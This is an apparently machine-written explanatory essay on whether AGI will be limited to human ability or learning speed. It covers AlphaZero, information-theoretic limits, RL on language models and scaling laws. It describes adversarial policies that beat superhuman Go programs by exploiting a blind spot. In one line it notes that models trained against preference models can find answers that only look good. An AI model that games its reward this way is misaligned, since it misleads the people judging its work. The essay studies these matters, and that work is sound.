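# Whether AGI will be limited to human ability and human learning speed

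## Yudkowsky's claim and the theoretical limit on learning

AI systems have learned mostly from people. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, spend the largest part of their training predicting text that people wrote, and some of the first strong Go programs began by copying the moves of good players. A machine that learns from human examples might never surpass the people it learns from, or might have to learn at something like their pace. Whether these limits exist matters most for *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), an AI able to do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. People could go on checking and correcting AGI's work if it levelled off near human skill, but they might lose that ability, perhaps quickly, if it kept improving.

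Eliezer Yudkowsky has given the best-known argument that AGI will not be limited to human ability or human learning speed. He is an American writer who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, and he has warned for about two decades that AGI could wipe out humanity. In June 2022 he published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which gives 43 numbered points on why he expects that outcome by default. The argument is the first point, Lethality 1, and is one paragraph long.

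### The text and its three claims

In the edition on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky begins the paragraph with AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind. After a day or so of playing against itself, with no human game records or strategy books, it overtook everything people had worked out about Go. He writes that anyone who expected a Go program to reach human level and then struggle to improve, because it would have nobody better to learn from, "would have relied on vacuum". He then claims more generally that "AGI will not be upper-bounded by human ability or human learning speed." He argues that a far more intelligent system could also manage with less evidence than people need. Theory does limit how much a learner can draw from an observation, since each new bit of information can eliminate at most half the probability of all the hypotheses in play, but the limit seems to him very high.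 He adds that, by default, events need not unfold slowly enough for people to react easily.

There are three claims here, and the phrase "human learning speed" combines the last two. The first is that an AI can exceed the ability of the people it learned from. People who deny this believe in a *human ability bound*, a supposed ceiling on an AI's skill set by the best people or by the human examples in its training. The second claim concerns *sample efficiency*, which is how little experience (games, words, actions, experiments) a learner needs to reach a given skill. A child who learns a card game in three hands is more sample-efficient than one who needs thirty. The third concerns *calendar speed*, which is how little real time a learner needs, however much experience it uses. A student who crams ten years of old exam papers into a weekend learns fast in calendar time, but may be no more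 sample-efficient than a classmate who spreads the same papers over a term.

A system can have one of these advantages without the others. AlphaZero became superhuman quickly by playing millions of games, far more than a person could play in a lifetime. This result supports the claims about ability and calendar speed, but not the claim about how much evidence a system needs.

Comparisons of sample efficiency also have to account for the *prior*, which is what a learner already assumes or knows before it starts a task. Someone who has driven for twenty years gets used to a rental car in minutes because they already know how to drive, so those minutes don't measure how quickly people learn to drive.

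Several more terms describe how present systems learn. *Self-play* trains a system on games against itself, with no human games. *Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict human-written text. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* trains a model on its own attempts at problems whose answers a computer can check. *In-context learning* is learning from what a model reads or observes during a task, without changing its stored parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of its training data. *Action efficiency* is the number of moves a player needs to solve an unfamiliar environment, compared with a human baseline.

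### Why the ceiling is high

Yudkowsky bases his argument about evidence on counting. Suppose that one of a million hypotheses is true, all equally likely at the start, and that a learner can only make yes-or-no observations. Nineteen observations have 2^19, or 524,288, possible patterns of answers, too few to give each hypothesis its own pattern. Twenty have 1,048,576. So a learner needs at least 20 observations to be sure of identifying the true hypothesis, and 20 are enough if each one rules out half of the remaining hypotheses. The number needed grows slowly, to 30 for a billion hypotheses and 40 for a trillion. By this standard, a learner that needs thousands of examples to choose among a million hypotheses is wasting most of the evidence.

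The parenthesis in Lethality 1 gets the limit slightly wrong. One observation can eliminate far more than half the probability if it comes as a surprise. Imagine that someone has left a set of keys in one of a hundred drawers, each equally likely. Opening a drawer has a 1 percent chance of turning up the keys, and if it does, that one look rules out 99 percent of the probability. But 99 times in 100 the look rules out a single drawer. What has a cap is the expected reduction in uncertainty. If the learner gives a "yes" the probability p, the expected reduction is at most

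H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits,

which peaks at one bit when p is one half. Finding the keys is worth 6.6 bits, yet the average yield of opening a drawer is only 0.08. Yudkowsky had stated the limit correctly fourteen years before the list, in *That Alien Message* (2008), where he wrote that one more bit "cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining hypotheses". The slip does his argument no harm, since lucky surprises only make learning faster.

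Theorists can also describe a learner at the theoretical limit, called Solomonoff induction after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. It considers all the computer programs that might be generating the observations. It starts by giving shorter programs exponentially more weight, then adjusts the weights by the rules of probability as the programs' predictions succeed or fail. According to *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), this method is the best possible in the sense that it makes the fewest prediction mistakes averaged over all computable environments, but no computer can run it. Approximations improve with more computing power, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for each modest gain.

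### When computation runs out first

A learner can therefore have all the evidence it needs and still fail. The standard example is learning a parity function from noisy data. For instance, an electrician might wire an unknown subset of 1,000 switches to a lamp, which lights when an odd number of the wired switches are up. The learner sees random settings of the switches, each with a report of whether the lamp was on, and one report in ten is wrong. It has to work out which switches are wired to the lamp. *Quantum approaches to learning parity with noise* (2026) defines the general problem as recovering a set of unknown true-or-false variables from linear equations, each of which holds with a probability between one half and one.

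At that error rate, each report carries at most about 0.53 bits of information about the wiring, so roughly 1,900 examples hold enough to settle 1,000 unknowns. A learner with unlimited computing power could try all 2^1000 subsets and keep the one that fits best, but no physical machine could do this. If the reports were perfectly reliable, the learner could quickly solve the puzzle by eliminating unknowns from simultaneous equations, but with noise, combining equations also combines their errors. The learner also can't approach the answer gradually, because any two different subsets agree about the lamp on exactly half of all settings, so a guess that has 999 switches right and one wrong does no better than a coin toss. *The subset parity learning problem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains why gradient-based learning, the step-by-step correction that trains today's neural networks,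 cannot learn parities in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size).

The classic general method, which Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman published in 2003, takes on the order of 2^(n/log n) steps for n switches, only a little better than trying every possibility. It also needs about that many examples. A learner that is short on computation can therefore need more data, and may look sample-inefficient for that reason alone.

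Nobody has proved that noisy parity is hard. A proof would also show that P differs from NP, meaning that some problems whose answers are easy to check cannot be solved quickly. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (2026) derives the hardness of a low-noise version from the presumed hardness of certain problems about error-correcting codes. In August, *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) still assumed that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for noisy parity.

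Assumptions of this kind can turn out to be false. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and released the model's proof along with a version in the proof-checking language Lean. Cook (2026) describes the hypothesis in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* as the conjecture that the worst-case time to solve a Boolean satisfiability problem (whether any choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true) is exponential. The refutation does not make P equal to NP, as Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, and it does not provide a polynomial-time algorithm for noisy parity. It has had no practical effect so far. Szeider (2026) calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm remains an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than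 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

It is less clear how much this should count against Yudkowsky. Parity is an extreme case, because a nearly correct solution earns no credit. A slightly wrong law of gravity still predicts most falling objects well, so a learner can improve it gradually. Genewein and colleagues note that good approximate solutions are often far easier to find than the worst-case limits suggest. The same limits also apply to people, so they give no reason to expect machines to stop at the human level in particular.

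### Deducing physics from a falling apple

Some data do not contain the answer at all. The best-known dispute over this is about how much could be learned from watching an apple fall, and it comes from Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message*. In the story, the average IQ on Earth is 140 by present standards, and stars begin to flicker at about one bit per second. Over six or seven weeks they deliver some four million bits, which encode a picture from a universe with different physics. Another picture comes ten years later, then another. By the third, physicists have a decent theory of how objects there move, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect. The senders are not very intelligent beings who run humanity's universe as a simulation, and humanity outwits them before they notice anything.

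The moral of the story is that even Einstein came nowhere near using sensory data efficiently. Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence that reasoned by the rules of probability and watched through a webcam would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. It might still rank Newton's theory higher, but Einstein's would be "under direct consideration". The story combines two advantages, however, because its humans draw more from each picture than the senders would and also get ten years to think about each one, while very little time passes for the senders. Much of the humans' apparent sample efficiency comes from spending more thought on each observation.

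In April 2023 titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, considered what a learner could get from actual video of the apple. It would learn a great deal from the first frames: that objects exist, occupy three dimensions and can speed up. Later frames would add less. Once the learner can predict frame 21 from the first 20, seeing it adds almost no information, because H(p) is close to zero when p is close to one.

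Gravity is harder to infer. Under Newton's law, all masses attract one another, but two apples half a metre apart pull on each other with a force of only a few trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. On camera, the apples fall side by side without moving closer together. For a learner that has never heard of the Earth, titotal observes, this is evidence against mutual attraction. A camera would record the same thing aboard an accelerating spaceship, or in a world where the ground pulls on everything with a constant force. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. General relativity is even harder to infer. The observations that favoured it over Newton's theory were a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century and the bending of starlight near the Sun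 during an eclipse, neither of which the camera records. As titotal summarises it, intelligence needs observations, and "those observations need to be fit for purpose".

Most of the bits in a photograph of an apple describe the apple's skin and the lawn behind it. A program that reproduces the photograph must specify a camera, a planet and an apple as well as the law of gravity, and these take far more code than the law. This weakens a possible defense of Yudkowsky's claim, which is that a photograph has more than enough data to identify general relativity because it holds megabytes, while a program for the theory might take less than a kilobyte.

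Whether the claim is true depends on what "consideration" means. Solomonoff induction considers every computable theory before the first frame arrives, so on a weak reading the claim is true but nearly trivial. titotal takes it to mean that the frames would make the theory reasonably likely, and the objection succeeds against that reading. But the objection doesn't bear on how AI compares with people. titotal grants that an AI with the same experiments could have found the laws of physics much faster than humanity did, and that no real AGI would be limited to three frames.

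In some cases better instruments would not help the learner either. In chaotic systems, such as turbulent fluids, tiny unmeasured differences grow until they ruin any forecast. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* says that a superintelligence might spot patterns in chaos that people have missed, but could not recover the information that the chaos has made unpredictable.

### Early reception

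Lethality 1 drew little opposition among researchers who worry about AI risk. Paul Christiano, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center who had earlier run OpenAI's language model alignment team (Filan, 2021), replied to the list within weeks. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) included the claim among his agreements. He wrote that AI systems will end up wildly superhuman and that there will probably be no strong technical obstacle right around the human level. He added that AI's part in intellectual work could go from a tiny minority to a large majority within a few years, though he expected a more gradual approach than Yudkowsky did. His agreement carries some weight because the two men differ on so much else. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, written for LessWrong's review of 2022, treats them as representatives of opposite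 camps. Christiano's agreement covers ability and, loosely, pace, but the passage does not address whether an AI could learn from less evidence than a person.

DeepMind's alignment team, which works on making AI systems pursue their developers' intended goals, went through the whole list that summer. In August, Victoria Krakovna published eight members' ratings as *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), noting that they did not speak for the company. Item 1 received some of the strongest agreement. One respondent agreed but rejected the implication that progress would be discontinuous. Another agreed strongly and suspected that this point was a major source of disagreement with the wider machine learning community. Eight people on a safety team are a small and unrepresentative sample, and some of them rated short summaries instead of Yudkowsky's text. The summary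 of item 1 combined ability and data efficiency in a single rating and omitted the sentence about time to react, so the ratings don't show which of the claims respondents found convincing.

Four years later Genewein and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, thought AI was unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence, at least where many AI systems work together. They thought it more plausible that progress would end when more computing power became unavailable or stopped improving results.

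## How AI systems exceed the people they learned from

### AlphaZero's training loop

AlphaZero, the program in Yudkowsky's paragraph, combines a neural network with a search. Given a board position, the network outputs a probability for every possible move, which serves as a first guess at what to play, and a number between −1 and 1 that estimates who will win. The search looks ahead to check the guess. The network's parameters are random at the start of training, so it plays randomly at first.

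*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program improves from there. Before each move, it runs 800 simulations from the current position. Each simulation steps through possible moves, favouring those the network rates highly, those that did well in earlier simulations and those it has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates who is winning, and the program includes that estimate in the average score of every move that led there. Moves that lead to bad positions get poor averages, so later simulations mostly avoid them. The share of simulations that went through each move becomes the search's probability for that move, and the program uses these probabilities to choose what to play. It plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine the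 winner.

The program then adjusts the network to reduce this error, plus a small penalty on large parameters:

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), v is the network's estimate of that result, and p(a) and π(a) are the probabilities that the network and the search gave to move a. Suppose the network gave a strange-looking move a 5 percent chance, but 480 of the search's 800 simulations went through it. Training then raises the network's probability for that move from 5 percent towards 60 percent. If the network also rated the position at 0.4, a mild advantage, and the player lost, the squared error is 1.96 and training lowers the rating.

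AlphaZero needs no human teacher because its search plays better than the network the search relies on. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports the difference for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor. The network alone had an Elo rating (a scale of playing strength) of 3,055, and the network with search had 5,185. A 200-point lead on this scale means winning about three games in four, and this gap is 2,130 points. The network can therefore always learn from the search. Once the network can guess immediately what used to take hundreds of simulations to find, the next search starts from better guesses and looks further ahead. The game results correct mistakes that the network and the search share, which could otherwise persist.

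### The record in Go

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero both learned without human games. AlphaGo Zero played only Go, and it used the board's symmetry to turn each position into eight by rotating and reflecting it. A new version of its network also had to beat the old one in 55 percent of games before replacing it. AlphaZero dropped both methods, and the same algorithm also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess). DeepMind published AlphaZero's results twice, from different training runs. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, December 2018) reports the later figures.

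| Go program | Training time | Games against itself | Time to overtake AlphaGo Lee | Match result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, short run | 3 days | 4.9 million | 36 hours | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee |
| AlphaGo Zero, long run | 40 days | 29 million | – | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero, 2017 | 34 hours | 21 million | 8 hours | 60–40 against AlphaGo Zero (short run) |
| AlphaZero, 2018 | 13 days | – | 30 hours | 61 percent of games against AlphaGo Zero (short run) |

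AlphaGo Lee defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. AlphaGo Master beat leading professionals 60–0 online the following January. Overtaking the best human play took between 8 and 36 hours, so Yudkowsky's "day or so" is about right for that, but too short for the full training in most of these runs. The speed also depended on hardware. In 2017 AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games and another 64 to train the network. Generating the same games on one chip would have taken about 19 years.

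The AlphaGo Zero team also tested whether human examples hold a program back. They trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of strong human players. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer variations that nobody had known. It was also slow to understand ladders, long chains of captures that beginners learn in their first lessons, so it wasn't simply learning Go in the same order as humans but faster.

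### Why Go is a favourable case

The loop needs exact rules, so that the program can simulate what follows from a move, as well as unlimited tries and a result that nobody can dispute. Go meets all three requirements, and a computer can play it without interacting with the outside world. A doctor choosing a treatment has no exact simulator of the patient, can't treat the same patient a million times, and may wait years to learn whether the choice was right.

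Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of deep learning, argued that people had also put more into these programs than DeepMind suggested when it described AlphaGo Zero as starting *tabula rasa*, or from a blank slate. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he pointed out that programmers had supplied the rules, the board layout and the tree search, and had chosen a type of network suited to patterns that recur across a board. He suspected that DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games, which had much less built in, would have failed at Go. A person can also play on a board of a different size, or answer a question about the position, without retraining from scratch.

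Some of the built-in structure was unnecessary. AlphaZero beat AlphaGo Zero without using the board symmetries, and DeepMind's later program MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go while planning with a learned model of the game. Both programs still used a built-in search procedure, and Marcus is right that the learning depended on it. But rules and a search procedure contain no examples of good play that could limit the program to a human standard, so his objection doesn't undermine the result about ability. It does weaken the case for generalizing from Go to everything else. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) conceded in *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's announcement of the final results, that systems with great skill at one task often fail when the task changes slightly.

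Superhuman Go programs can also fail at Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which also learns by self-play. The attacker was trained with less than 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. It wins mainly by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, which KataGo doesn't defend until too late. The attacker otherwise plays poorly and loses to most amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who co-wrote the paper, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help.

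The weakness has been hard to remove. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker searched for weaknesses and KataGo trained against it. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's computation, then won 81 percent of its games. Switching to another type of network didn't help either. They suspect self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against itself may rarely reach the positions it misjudges, and training can correct only the mistakes that come up in its games.

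These defeats don't show that AI is limited to human ability. KataGo still beats professionals who play ordinary Go, and it took another program to find the trick. But "superhuman" here describes average results, and a system can be far better than people on average while missing something a novice would see.

### Whether imitation limits language models

Language models start with only human examples. If a person made a mistake in the training text, a model scores better in pretraining by predicting the mistake than by correcting it. On this view, a perfect predictor of human text would write exactly as well as people do. DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo Zero, its Go-playing system, similarly warned that human data might "impose a ceiling" on systems trained on it.

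Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a piece of text can take far more ability than writing it. For example, someone can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the factors, but predicting the factors from the product requires factorising it, which is much harder. The results section of a scientific paper records what an experiment found, and predicting it well would mean knowing the outcome in advance. Someone who can predict another person's mistake also need not be prone to it. Training a model to predict text therefore keeps rewarding improvement long after the model reaches human level.

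Readers on LessWrong mostly accepted that conclusion but disputed what Yudkowsky inferred from it. He had called it "naked mathematical truth" that the task is harder than being a human. One critic answered that being a human has no upper limit of difficulty either, because people could always do better at what they attempt. Others noted that a task can reward an ability that a given network never acquires. No language model can instantly factorise the product of large primes, for example, even though doing so would lower its prediction error. A model also may not show all its abilities when someone asks it to continue a text. Even if it could detect every error in a weak student's essay, it would still continue the essay in the style of a weak student.

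A model trained only to imitate people can sometimes outperform them. *Transcendence* (2024), by Edwin Zhang and colleagues, describes a model trained on chess games between players rated no higher than 1000. It played at about 1500 when the researchers had it choose the moves it assigned the highest probability, instead of sampling from the full range. Weak players blunder in different ways, so the most common move in a position is often sound, much as the majority answers in a quiz can outscore every contestant. Choosing the most common move cancels only the mistakes that players don't share. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 showed no such gain.

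### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards brings back part of AlphaZero's loop. A model writes several solutions to a problem, and training makes the successful ones more probable. Success is again unambiguous, and the model can make as many attempts as its developers' computing power allows. But the usual method has no search that reliably produces better solutions than the model would, and no opponent that improves along with the model. If a model has a one in a thousand chance of solving a problem, a batch of 16 tries will contain a success less than 2 percent of the time, and without a success there is nothing to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) states that the problems that most need new ways of reasoning are the ones that give no learning signal.

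Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. The argument began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025), which compared models before and after this training using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. The trained models did better with a few attempts, but the original "base" models overtook them with tens or hundreds. This can happen if training makes a model more reliable on some problems but unable to solve others. Suppose a base model has a 5 percent chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while a trained model always solves 70 percent of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model leads by 70 percent to 5, but with 64 attempts at each, the base model leads by 96 percent to 70.

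Later work has supported this for short training runs. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Before that training, the model could already solve all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Longer training did add a modest amount of reasoning ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes the strongest claim, that pretraining sets the "true ceiling" and no later training can bring out an ability that pretraining did not supply.

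One objection to this measure is that a model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right number through bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct, and the trained models then outperformed the base models at every number of attempts. The curriculum study reports that its trained model solved more problems than the base model even with 256 attempts each. But its method adds guidance from a teacher, so the result doesn't show that a model can make this gain on its own.

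*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) describes a more controlled test. Researchers taught a model invented operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for applying two in succession. The model could then handle longer chains that it had never practised, while ordinary training on the same material did not produce this ability. Much of what people mean by a new skill is combining known steps in new ways. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the debate over whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities unresolved. It suggests that reinforcement learning sharpens what a model can already do but may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its competence.

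The dispute matters less for the human ability bound than it first appears. AlphaZero had no pretraining, so reinforcement learning doesn't in general need pretraining to set its level. An ability can also be present in a base model but too improbable to be of practical use. An untrained Go network playing at random gives some probability to every legal game, including a perfect one. Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Training for Language Models*, note that the probability of a particular text typically falls exponentially with its length, and that the number of samples needed to see it once is about one divided by that probability. Suppose a proof depends on 50 decisions and a base model gets each right one time in ten. It would need about 10^50 attempts. If training raises the odds to nine in ten at each step, about 200 attempts are enough. One could describe this as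 bringing out an existing ability, but only the trained model can prove the theorem in practice.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a good test of whether AI is limited to human ability, because an open problem has no human solution to imitate and a proof checker such as Lean can confirm every step. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026). The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

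How far the agents went beyond people depends partly on where the method came from. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took it up after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says the prompts Buckmaster typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model. If Buckmaster is right, the agents completed a plan that others had started. That is still more than anyone had published, but it is weaker evidence that the agents could have devised the plan themselves.

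OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, released on October 6 with a version for Lean, is stronger evidence. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is at least as hard as solving any problem whose answers are easy to check. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. The model learned its mathematics from people, then proved something none of them had managed to prove. This is hard to reconcile with the view that AI systems are limited to the level of their training examples, whether the proof resulted from pretraining, reinforcement learning or a very large number of attempts.

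### Tasks without a cheap check

Much intellectual work has no automatic checker like Lean. Nobody can quickly verify that a peace plan will hold or that a company should enter a new market. Developers often use a second model instead, trained to predict which answers people will prefer. This allows some progress beyond human performance, since people can recognise a better novel than they could write. But human judgment then becomes the limit, and a model trained to score well may find answers that only look good, just as the Go attacker found positions that KataGo misjudged. Hongler and colleagues say that building a suitable training environment for a new task can be "very difficult or impossible".

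They propose generating games from a language model's probabilities. For instance, a player might earn points for a hint that raises the probability the model assigns to a known solution. A computer can calculate this score without asking anyone. The proposal rests on several untested assumptions, including that such games can stand in for any useful sequence of tasks. Because the scores come from a model of human text, they may also be low for ideas that no one has had before.

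In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued that human data is running out as a source of progress and that AI should learn mainly from the consequences of its own actions in the world. A health assistant could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and a tutor from exam results. Silver has since left DeepMind and founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to build systems that learn from experience instead of human data.

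The real world does provide feedback, but slowly, and it doesn't allow millions of repeated attempts. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) gave protein folding as their first example of a problem beyond Go that similar methods might solve. DeepMind made a breakthrough on that problem three years later with AlphaFold, but AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

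## How much experience AI needs compared with people

A person playing ten games of Go a day would need more than 5,700 years to play as many games as AlphaZero did in 2017, which was 21 million. The claim that AI can learn from less experience than people therefore needs other evidence.

### The gap in language

Language models also learn from far more experience than people do. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million words by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). A model trained on 20 trillion tokens has used about 100,000 times as much text as a person, and one trained on 200 trillion has used about a million times as much. Some of the extra text gives models breadth, since nobody learns tax law,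 organic chemistry and forty languages from 200 million words. But a model trained on only 200 million words would not come close to an adult in any of these subjects.

Patel thinks the gap persists after pretraining. AI companies pay hundreds of experts per skill to write sample answers and grading rules, even for jobs as narrow as polishing Word documents. During reinforcement learning, a model then attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand times as much data for their self-driving cars, even if the teenager's previous 16 years of life count as training data. He suspects that AI has improved in recent years mainly because developers gave it more and better data, and that it has not become much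 better at learning from each example.

### Whether larger models would close the gap

Larger models need less data to reach a given level of error. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, while Patel estimates that current frontier models have roughly 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to a parameter, models as large as the brain might learn from as little data as people do.

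The best-known scaling law suggests that they would not. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published it in 2022, along with a model called Chinchilla, after training more than 400 language models of different sizes. It predicts a model's error as

error = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data. The second term is the extra error from having a finite model, and the third is the extra error from having finite data. The constants A, B, a and b come from fitting the formula to the results.

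The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to N times D, so a developer on a fixed budget has to trade one against the other. The best split, which researchers call compute-optimal, is the point where a 1 percent increase in either would reduce the error equally. This happens when

a·A/N^a = b·B/D^b

The model-size term is then b/a times the data term, and the two add up to (1 + b/a)·B/D^b. If the model becomes infinitely large, the size term disappears. The data term can then grow to that whole total without making the model any worse, so the model can manage with a smaller amount of data, D′:

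B/D′^b = (1 + b/a)·B/D^b, and therefore D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

With the exponents that Hoffmann's team published, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed by a factor of about 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten. That would shrink a 100,000-fold gap between AI and people to about 12,000-fold. Patel concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether".

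The printed exponents were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed most of the data from a graph in the original paper and found that the fitting software had stopped too early. Their corrected exponents, about 0.35 and 0.37, lower the saving to a factor of 7.1. Other plausible values don't increase the saving much either. When both exponents equal b, the saving is 2^(1/b), so b would have to be about 0.06 to close a 100,000-fold gap.

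The argument's weak point is that it applies the formula far beyond the data it was fitted to. Hoffmann's team trained models of up to about 16 billion parameters on at least 5 billion tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula fitted badly only for the five runs with the least data for their size, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. A brain that has taken in 200 million words has 0.000002 words per synapse. Those five runs had unusually high errors, however, so they don't support the hope that size will make up for missing data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the original advice on balancing model size and data, but that advice applies to the middle of the range, not to this extreme.

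The formula also assumes that model size and data reduce the error independently. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two interact, and that the standard formula errs most when one is large and the other small. Raising the sum of the size and data terms to a fitted power before adding E makes predictions 1.5 to 3 times more accurate. This changes the fitted exponents, but keeping the error constant still means keeping that sum constant, so the derivation still works and the saving from an infinitely large model remains finite.

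A third assumption is that the training method stays the same. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked in *Pre-training under infinite compute* how well a model could do with unlimited computing power but only 200 million tokens, about Patel's figure for a human upbringing. With standard methods, models that were too large or saw the same text too many times began to memorise their training text, and their error on new text rose. The team improved the results by penalising large parameters about 30 times more strongly than usual and averaging the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match their best one, even with unlimited computing power. In a separate test on mathematical text, their methods got better results from 4 billion tokens than the usual settings got from 73 billion.

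So better methods can move the curve that Patel treats as fixed, but the gains so far are much too small. Even if the 5.17-fold gain and the 8.5-fold saving from size multiplied fully, the total would be only 44-fold.

### What people know before they start

Another reply is that these comparisons are unfair because they set a person with years of experience against a network that starts from random numbers. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people rely on what they already know. They built a simple game in which a character must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and monsters, and gave players no instructions. They also redrew the game to remove familiar cues without changing how it worked. A new group of 120 people played each version.

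| Version of the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Empty space filled with textures that look like platforms | 4.7 minutes |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins in place of monsters | 6.1 minutes |
| Platforms and ladders that all look different | 7.6 minutes |
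| Objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 minutes |
| All the visual cues removed | 20 minutes |

In the last version, players died 40 times on average, up from about three, and moved almost at random. Many said they could finish only by memorising the game. Prior knowledge accounts for much of people's speed.

Prior knowledge may not account for all of people's advantage. In a smaller game of the same kind, people needed about 3,000 key presses and a reinforcement learning program needed about 4 million, more than 1,300 times as many. Removing the visual cues from the larger game slowed people by a factor of only 11. These ratios come from different games, and players in the hardest version still knew that things fall and that the left arrow key moves a character left, so a person with no prior knowledge would have done worse. But the difference between the ratios is large enough that people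 may also have a better way of learning.

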